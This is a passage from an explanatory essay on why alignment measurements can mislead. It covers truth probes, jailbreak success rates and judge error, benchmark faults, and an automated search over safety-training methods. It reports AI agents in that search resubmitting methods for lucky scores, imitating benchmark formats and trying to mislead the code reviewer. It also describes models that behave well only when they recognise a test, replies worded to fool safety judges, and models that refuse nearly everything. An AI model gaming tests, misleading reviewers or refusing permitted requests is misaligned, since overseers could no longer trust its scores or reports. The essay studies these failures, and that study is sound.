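The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when the probe gives one of the answers a probability of 0. This term keeps the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

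Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. The loss is the same for a probe and its exact opposite, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever was more accurate.

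Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss also fails to single out truth. Take any yes-or-no feature of a question. Set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 if the question has the feature, and do the reverse if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The feature could be whether the question begins with a vowel:

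| Question | Correct answer | Begins with a vowel | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are cats mammals? | yes | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do fish have fur? | no | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the Moon a star? | no | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are 2^1000 ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each has a loss of zero. A second theorem shows that for any probe, even an imperfect one, there are others with the same loss that give arbitrary answers, once a small bias in the original formula is corrected.

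The theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every such feature or that training would find it. CCS might still work if truth were the feature that training finds most easily. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of prompts about movie reviews. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

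Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a random word at the end of a prompt is unrealistic, so they also tried prompts that stated the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt only described Alice's general views, and almost half the probes learned her opinion on the affected examples. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Burns and colleagues had trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, but the theorems give no reason to expect that run to track the truth.

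*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later attempt to improve on CCS, accepts that the most prominent feature left after normalization may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in more sophisticated methods, because a language model can represent what a character believes as well as what it knows itself. A program can compute the CCS loss almost without error, and a search could bring it arbitrarily close to zero, but a low loss would not show whether the probe had found the model's knowledge or a character's opinion.

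## Refusal and jailbreak rates

A model's refusals are visible in its replies, unlike its beliefs. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as help building a bomb. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. Researchers who do red teaming, which means testing models by attacking them, usually report the ASR. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. Researchers could search for safer training recipes by using the ASR as the score and trying to reduce it to zero.

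### What goes into an attack success rate

A refusal or jailbreak rate depends on a list of harmful requests, a set of attacks that reword or disguise them, and a judge that decides which replies count as successes. Any of the three can make the rate an inaccurate measure of how readily the model would help someone do harm.

| Part | Gap | How it arises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | Sampling | Users will ask for things that aren't on the list |
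| | Meaning | Some requests on the list are harmless |
| Attacks | Sampling | Attackers will use methods the researchers didn't try |
| | Meaning | The rate may count a request as broken if any one of several hundred attempts worked |
| Judge | Calculation | It misclassifies replies by its own criterion |
| | Meaning | Its criterion for harm differs from the developer's |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found examples of most of these in well-cited studies. One study's 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. It also reported that jailbreaks worked best on requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibited, with success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and her colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering only one would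 clearly break the policy.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Another study reported an ASR of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older method drew only one. If a model complies with some request 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of 392 replies complies is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 plain requests without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies increased. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model, though with a slightly different judge.

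A reader often can't tell which kind of rate a paper reports. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) therefore lists the counting rule, the text of the requests and the settings of each attack among the records another researcher would need to repeat an evaluation.

### From string matching to LLM judges

Early studies measured jailbreak success by string matching, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot help with that" as a success. The method takes little compute, and everyone who runs it gets the same number. But Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can avoid these phrases without containing anything useful to an attacker. In one of Wan and colleagues' examples, string matching counts an attack as successful even though the model, asked for fake news, writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered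 Tesla and adds that it is false.

In a search, counting an answer as a refusal would be a worse error than counting a refusal as an answer. A training recipe could bring the string-matching score to zero by teaching the model to open every reply with an apology and then answer the question.

String matching also agrees poorly with newer LLM judges. *PandaGuard* (2025) compared it with three of them using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The kappa values ranged from 0.071 to 0.126.

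Two judges from 2024 are now common reference points. *HarmBench* (2024) trained a classifier on GPT-4 labels to decide whether a reply is an instance of a described harmful behavior, and the classifier agreed with human labels about as often as GPT-4 did. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) scores refusals as zero and grades other replies on how specific and convincing they are. Both judges showed almost no bias, meaning their average scores were close to the average human score. But errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, and a search can still exploit the errors in its favor.

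Mu ran six judges on 400 replies that three people had labelled. JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each, was the most accurate, agreeing with the human labels 92.3% of the time. StrongREJECT came next at 89.5%, then HarmBench at 88.3%. JADES still flagged 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. A second set left out refusals and kept 330 harder replies, of which 73 were real successes. JailbreakBench, which asks an LLM for a single verdict, was 85.5% accurate on this set, but 35% of the replies it flagged as successes were failures. A program that always answered "failed" would have been 78% accurate.

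The judges also make different mistakes. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one attack. A human annotator had counted 48 of the replies as successes.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other replies flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| String matching | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 |

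By the human labels, the two models were about equally vulnerable (4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3). The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, mostly because it missed fake news and fake reviews written by Llama 3. OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%, because it flagged 32 of Llama 3's refusals, most of them refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. If a search had been comparing two training recipes that produced these models, the choice of judge would have decided which recipe it kept.

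Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm, so a more careful judge would not remove it. Wan and colleagues' annotator counted instructions for making a weapon as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do damage. Another researcher might reasonably reverse these rules. Only five of the 76 papers wrote their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. With one LLM judge that grades replies from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if a grade of 3 counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

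### What judge error does to a low rate

Small judge errors matter most when harmful replies are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 1% of attacks, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful replies and flags 2% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless replies. The reported rate is 288 in 10,000, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flags are wrong.

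In general, if α is the true rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags, then the expected result is

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

A developer who knows both error rates can solve this equation for α and recover the 1%. But when α is low, a small mistake in an assumed error rate can make the estimate far off. If she assumes the judge flags 2% of harmless replies when it really flags 2.5%, she will estimate 1% from a reported rate of 2.9%, although the true rate is about 0.4%.

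A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless replies from the first system, but 90% and 30% from the second. They also cite a jailbreak paper which found that judges often mistook a particular kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for compliance.

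A search can take advantage of such differences by changing how replies look to the judge. Here are four versions of the model in the first example, each tested on 10,000 attacks:

| Version of the model | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 90 | 198 | 2.9% |
| Never gives a harmful reply | 0 | 200 | 2.0% |
| Words its harmless replies so that the judge makes half as many false flags | 90 | 99 | 1.9% |
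| Also words its harmful replies so that the judge misses 34% of them | 66 | 99 | 1.7% |

The last two versions do as much harm as the original, but a search would rank either of them above the model that does none. Such changes can be simple. For example, a model could avoid many of OpenAI Moderation's false flags by refusing without mentioning bombs. The 34% in the last row is the original 10% plus 24 percentage points, the largest rise in missed harmful replies that *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found after changes such as a different writing style. The paper also found that when harmful replies were deliberately altered to fool the judge, some judges classified every one as safe.

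An attack that optimizes against a judge can appear to succeed by exploiting the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful during five kinds of attack. People rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so 78% of the flags were wrong. (The paper's text gives 78% as the harmful share, which doesn't fit its counts.) One of the attacks generates up to 10,000 replies to a request and keeps the one the judge scores highest, so it had many chances to collect false flags. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct. As the attacks continued to optimize, human ratings of the replies' harmfulness stayed about the same.

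The paper's title refers to the performance of four other judges on these replies, which was only slightly better than chance. This doesn't contradict the accuracies of around 90% that Mu found, because one judge had already labeled every reply in the audit harmful, so easy cases such as plain refusals were mostly missing. A search would also tend to end up with replies that are hard for its judge to classify, so the audit is the better guide to how a judge would perform in a search. Using several judges helped little, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

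### Zero failures in 1,000 trials

As with the earlier test of 3,000 conversations, finding no harmful replies only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If a perfect judge finds none in 1,000 independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate p is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)^1000, is about 5%. If the judge misses 10% of harmful replies, the limit rises to about 0.33%.

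This bound also applies only to the distribution the trials were drawn from, whereas an attacker will keep using any prompt that works. If one in 1,000 wordings of a request always succeeds and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds that wording succeeds every time. A test of 1,000 random wordings has a 37% chance of missing it.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that a heavily used model will produce failures its developers never saw in testing, even without an attacker.

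In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss by checking only one reply per request. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. They first took the reply each model produces when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 random replies to each request.

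| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of this increase may be judge error. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 tries. The judge here was StrongREJECT, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that most of its flags were wrong under attack.

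Sampling 10,000 replies to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events:

1. Make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, so that it refuses less often.
2. Sample replies from the unsafe version and have the judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Multiply each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one, and average over all the replies, counting harmless ones as zero.

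For example, suppose the original model gives one harmful reply with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives it half the time. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, that reply turns up about 250 times. Each occurrence has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. If we took the 500 samples from the original model instead, we would have a 95% chance of never seeing that reply.

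The unsafe version has to stay close to the original, or a few replies with very large weights will dominate the average. So Angell and colleagues blended the two models' predictions and used the unsafe one only for the beginning of each reply. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

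The estimates also depended heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 non-adversarial paraphrases of each request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about one in eight million to 28% with the worst paraphrase. Rates measured on 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But both groups came from the same source, so the forecast doesn't cover someone looking for wording that gets a harmful reply.

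The method needs access to the model's weights, and the judge's mistakes carry over into its estimates. In a search, a training recipe might block the direction used to make the unsafe version. That version may then stop producing harmful replies, and the estimate can fall even if the original model is no safer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which checks estimators against known probabilities, lists collapse to zero among their failure modes. One estimator it tested overestimates, most of all for the rarest events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) avoids the unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and devoting more of its samples to half-written replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

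Other methods predict the effect of repeated attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) adapts one called SABER, which uses about 100 samples to predict the success rate of 1,000 attempts.

### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every message would be useless, but its true attack success rate would be zero, the best possible score. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests. Only three of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review also measured utility.

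Over-refusal tests are meant to rule this solution out. XSTest, one of the best known, contains safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. A search could discard any recipe whose model refuses more than, say, 5% of these questions and minimize ASR among the rest.

Scoring attack success rate (ASR) together with an over-refusal test excludes the model that always refuses, but it leaves others nearly as bad. A training recipe could teach the model to answer questions that look like those in the over-refusal test and refuse anything else that sounds risky. It could also make the model worse at chemistry, so that it fails to give useful help with weapons. That would lower the ASR under a judge that requires useful answers. The model would still attempt every safe question, so an over-refusal test that counts refusals would not detect that it had become worse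 at chemistry.

The two scores can also conflict over the same request. If the list of harmful requests includes the question about dating apps, refusing it lowers a recipe's ASR, though a sensible over-refusal test would penalize the refusal. Someone also has to decide how much each kind of failure counts, because a program can apply the weights but can't work out which ones are right. Suppose recipe A gives an ASR of 3% and refuses 2% of safe questions, while recipe B gives 1% and refuses 10%. A wins if both failures count equally, but B wins if a harmful reply is ten times as bad as a needless refusal.

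### What a single jailbreak proves

A verified jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof". Further testing can't overturn it, but one new attack can overturn a finding that attacks rarely succeed.

The minimum standard for safeguards set by the AI safety organization FAR.AI has this asymmetry. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) state in *AI Security Leaderboard* that a model that fails the standard certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but a model that meets it may still be insecure. In July 2026 they combined publicly known techniques to test models on chemical, biological, nuclear, explosive and cyber misuse. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

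| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows answer the question for those models if the judge's verdicts are correct. An average can also be far below what a skilled attacker achieves. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the experts'.

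The zeros in the other two rows are much weaker evidence, though still useful for comparing models. Even if the 1,000 random combinations were a uniform sample of the more than 100 million possible, the 0.3% bound would mean that 300,000 of them could still work. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which they describe as powerful but often more expensive. They therefore report only a lower bound on the cost of breaking these two models.

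A search for jailbreaks can use an unreliable judge as a filter, because a person can read the few best results at the end and discard the false ones. A final check by hand isn't enough in a search for defenses, because even if a person checked every reply, the defense could still fail on prompts nobody tried.

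## Benchmark scores and behavioural audits

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, such as a list of harmful requests with fixed attacks and a fixed judge. Researchers have written benchmarks for most of the failures that alignment work tries to prevent, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. Each has a fixed set of items (the questions or situations the model faces), usually a label giving the right response to each, and a rule that turns the responses into a score. If the rule is simple, the score is an exact count, since two people who apply the rule to the same responses get the same number, but that count can still be a poor guide to safety.

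R-Judge, for example, contains 571 records of AI agents at work, of which 52.7% carry the label "unsafe", and a model has to pick those out. Its headline score is F1, the same mix of precision and recall that researchers use to grade autoencoders. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated what a program would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. Its recall would be 1, since it catches every unsafe record, and its precision only 0.527, so

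F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 real models tested scored lower than a model that calls every record unsafe, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A search over training recipes could therefore overtake those five by teaching a model to call everything unsafe.

Scoring by specificity, the share of safe records that the model recognizes as safe, gives 0 to a program that always answers "unsafe" but a perfect score to one that always answers "safe". Balanced accuracy is the better choice because it gives both programs 0.5. It still measures how well a model judges records of other agents, while a developer may want to know how the model itself behaves as an agent.

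*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure in which researchers turn an abstract idea such as honesty into particular scenarios, then reduce the responses to a number. In 68% of the benchmarks it covers, the model answers a single message, although people use models in long conversations and as agents.

### Wrong items

Coding benchmarks show that good problems are hard to produce even when a program can check the answers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source software projects, and it checks a model's fix by running the project's tests. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates.

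OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82. Some tests demanded details the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for more than the problem asked, including one set of tests that covered three bugs when the problem described only one.

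A model that failed all 82 faulty problems could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement was therefore in problems that a good programmer might fail. A model could still pass some of these by having memorized the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, so all of them had been trained on at least part of the benchmark.

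OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes an outside audit that judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, a narrower fault than "broken".

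An overly strict test makes a search reject some good candidates. A test that checks too little is more dangerous because it accepts incomplete fixes, which a search will tend to collect. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, against 4.1% for the pipeline, so automation undercounted this error. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

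Experienced engineers can usually agree on whether a bug is fixed, but they would find it harder to agree on whether a reply is deceptive or biased. There is therefore little reason to expect cleaner labels in alignment benchmarks.

### What the scores track

A benchmark with perfect items can still measure something other than what it is named for. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety scores rise as models become more capable. They combined a set of chat models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. They computed the rank correlation between this score and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

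MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common tests of alignment with human preferences, had rank correlations of 79% and 62% with capability. These are about as strong as the correlations between pairs of capability tests, which averaged 67.5%. Ren and colleagues called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They also noted that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

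Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. Model rankings often agreed only weakly between safety benchmarks in the same group. Scores on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

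Wang and colleagues found similar disagreement among benchmarks for AI agents. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but had the lowest specificity on R-Judge. These tests cover different behaviors, so the disagreement doesn't invalidate either one. But AgentHarm gives an agent that tries to do harm and fails the same credit as one that refuses, so a weak model can look safe. Wang and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions from small comparisons, since the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety was −0.64 across their first seven models and +0.02 across all 18.

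In a search, a recipe can raise its score on an alignment benchmark by making the model more or less capable overall, depending on the benchmark. The researcher therefore needs to measure capability separately and watch for changes in both directions.

### Audits, and models that recognize a test

A fixed list of items also becomes easier to overfit the more often a search uses it. One response is to generate new situations for every test. Petri, an open-source tool from 2025, does this with two LLMs:

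1. A researcher writes a short "seed" that describes the behavior to look for.
2. An auditor model invents a scenario from the seed and holds a conversation with the model under test.
3. A judge model reads the transcript and grades the worst behavior in it from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least safe.

One jailbreak rubric scores a clear refusal 1 and concrete, usable help with the harmful request 8 to 10. An audit like this fixes the seed and the rubric but leaves the items open, so a model can't memorize the items. But the score varies between runs and depends on an LLM judge, which is prone to the errors already described for jailbreak judges.

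Benchmarks and behavioural audits both assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness". It can lead to the adversarial Goodhart effect, but a search could exploit it even if the model isn't scheming. Suppose one recipe makes a model honest everywhere, and another makes it honest only in conversations that resemble tests. Both get the same score, so the search is as likely to return the second recipe as the first.

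Researchers have two partial defenses. Anthropic lists better realism among the improvements in Petri 2.0, so that scenarios look less like tests. Researchers can also have the judge grade how openly the model mentions being tested and reject recipes that raise this grade, but a model that recognizes a test without mentioning it would pass this check.

### A search over ten alignment failures

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an AI agent to reduce flattery, political bias and jailbreaks through further training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports what appears to be the largest published search over alignment benchmarks, run at Anthropic. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed 1,601 training methods for ten failures, working on one failure at a time in small open models with 2 to 7 billion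 parameters.

| Failure | What counts against the model | Hidden test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | New dataset, with pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | A different family of jailbreaks |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | Harmful or covert grabs for advantage | New games from the same collection |
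| Deception | Stating what it knows to be false under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a given source doesn't support | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Social bias | Letting a person's group shape the text | Two-person scenes, new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | A regulation left out of the search |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal | Choices in text-adventure games |
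| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers without knowledge | Science questions |

The loop is close to FunSearch's, but it searches over training recipes instead of short functions. Four agents first survey the literature. Five others then each propose a method and write a short paper about it before seeing any results. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or text from a stronger model. Each accepted method trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result on a shared leaderboard. The run ends after 48 hours or when progress stalls.

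Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 0.75 of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these values (the n-th root of the product of n numbers). If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0 of the gaps on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 0.53, but its geometric mean is 0. A method that closes 0.5 on all three scores 0.5 on both measures, so it ranks higher under the geometric mean.

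The rule visibly affected the sycophancy results. The best method closed about 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only about 26%, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third.

The agents never saw test examples, and the hidden data was stored under an account that their processes couldn't read. But they saw their scores on each benchmark, so they could adapt to the tests indirectly. Before admitting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues checked about 25 of its items and 25 model responses by hand. That is enough to catch gross faults, but if 3% of the labels were wrong, a check of 25 random items would have a 47% chance of missing them all.

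### The capability gate

To guard against methods that make a model safer by making it less useful, the evaluator also tested every trained model on general knowledge (300 questions), school mathematics (200) and following precise instructions (200). It rejected a method if the 95% interval around any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's interval on the same test.

This gate allows large drops. At a score of 75% on 200 items, the interval extends about 6 points each way, so two intervals overlap until the drop reaches about 12 points. Chen and colleagues give a range of 11 to 13 points and say that the gate rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. Instruction-following fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce falls in all ten. Safety training may simply reduce instruction-following,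 but a search for the highest score among methods that pass a gate will also tend to use up whatever drop the gate allows.

The knowledge score stayed level or rose for eight of the ten models, but instruction-following fell for all of them, so the gains in safety scores are hard to explain as the kind of general improvement Ren and colleagues worried about.

### What the search found

According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. On the hidden benchmarks, the top leaderboard method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then ran two more tests on the leading method with the best hidden score for each failure. The gains held when they applied these methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits of one, three and five turns, the trained models were safer than the originals for almost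 every failure and audit length.

Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a held-out test of the method they chose. Petri was still held out, because nothing in these runs depended on its scores.

They also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. After 6.4 hours on average, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers attempted. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

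For two of the failures, they audited methods from several points on the leaderboard, 100 times each:

| Model | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method at the 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower audit scores are safer. Methods with better benchmark scores also had safer audits up to about the middle of the leaderboard, with little further gain above it. The top deception method was no safer than the median one, within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations: the methods may have gained all they could from the benchmarks, small models with brief training may have reached their limit, or the gains may continue too slowly to show up in four points. The weakest deception method scored slightly above zero on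 the benchmarks but made the model worse in the audit.

### What happened with a single benchmark

The most useful result for the Goodhart question comes from a control experiment in which Chen and colleagues ran a prompt-injection search on one benchmark instead of several. The winner closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% (worse than the untrained model) and 2.0%.

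A repeat of the experiment with jailbreaks used three teams, each optimizing a different benchmark. The teams trained and scored 453 methods, and every team improved its score on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks a team had not optimized, its winning method's average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

These runs also limited refusals of harmless requests, and many methods exceeded the limit. On HarmBench, rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for accepted ones. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, though the limit required at least 58%. Without the limit, the search would have returned models that refused nearly everything.

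### Cheating and luck

After the runs, Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for attempted cheating, some for more than one reason. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved the code. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

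The monitor depends on agents revealing their intentions. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention any plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even an honest search biases the best score upward, because it is the maximum of about 150 noisy ones. As a rough calculation, suppose there are three benchmarks of 200 items each and the model starts at 50% on them. Sampling alone then gives the average gap closed a standard deviation of about 4 points. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors independent, the best would appear about 11 points better than the rest. That would matter little for deception, where the reported figure was 82%, but it could be a large part of the 26% reported for sycophancy. Methods tested on the same items share some of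 their sampling error, so the true bias is probably smaller, and the later tests aren't biased in the same way.

### Optimizing the audit itself

In further runs, Chen and colleagues used Petri as the score. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B, to reduce ten harmful behaviors at once. With ten scores, a geometric mean would be zero too often, so the researchers took the mean over only the behaviors that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A method that closed half the gap on one behavior and did nothing for the other nine would score 0.05.

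Both searches improved the average Petri grade, which fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger. Methods also had to pass gates against gibberish, over-refusal, evaluation awareness and a significant loss on any one behavior. Of the 73 methods rejected for the smaller model, 69 failed the over-refusal gate.

The highest-scoring rejected method scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best one that passed. The winner barely passed, with an over-refusal interval of 1.024 to 1.071 against a limit of 1.024. The winner for the larger model cleared its limit by 0.001. Both may refuse slightly more than the original models, and a rerun of the audit could have rejected either. Because the audit has sampling noise, a long search can find methods that pass it by chance, just as it can find methods that score well on the benchmark by chance.

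In the most ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early checkpoint (a saved, unfinished version) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

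The two percentages are not quite comparable. The 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts to raise this score, with no separate audit afterward, while the released model's 72% came from Anthropic's full production training. The result shows that a small, well-chosen dataset can produce large gains on the audit, but not that the checkpoint was nearly as safe as the released model. Chen and colleagues say that the finding covers only the ten failures they measured and doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

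### How far this answers the Goodhart worry

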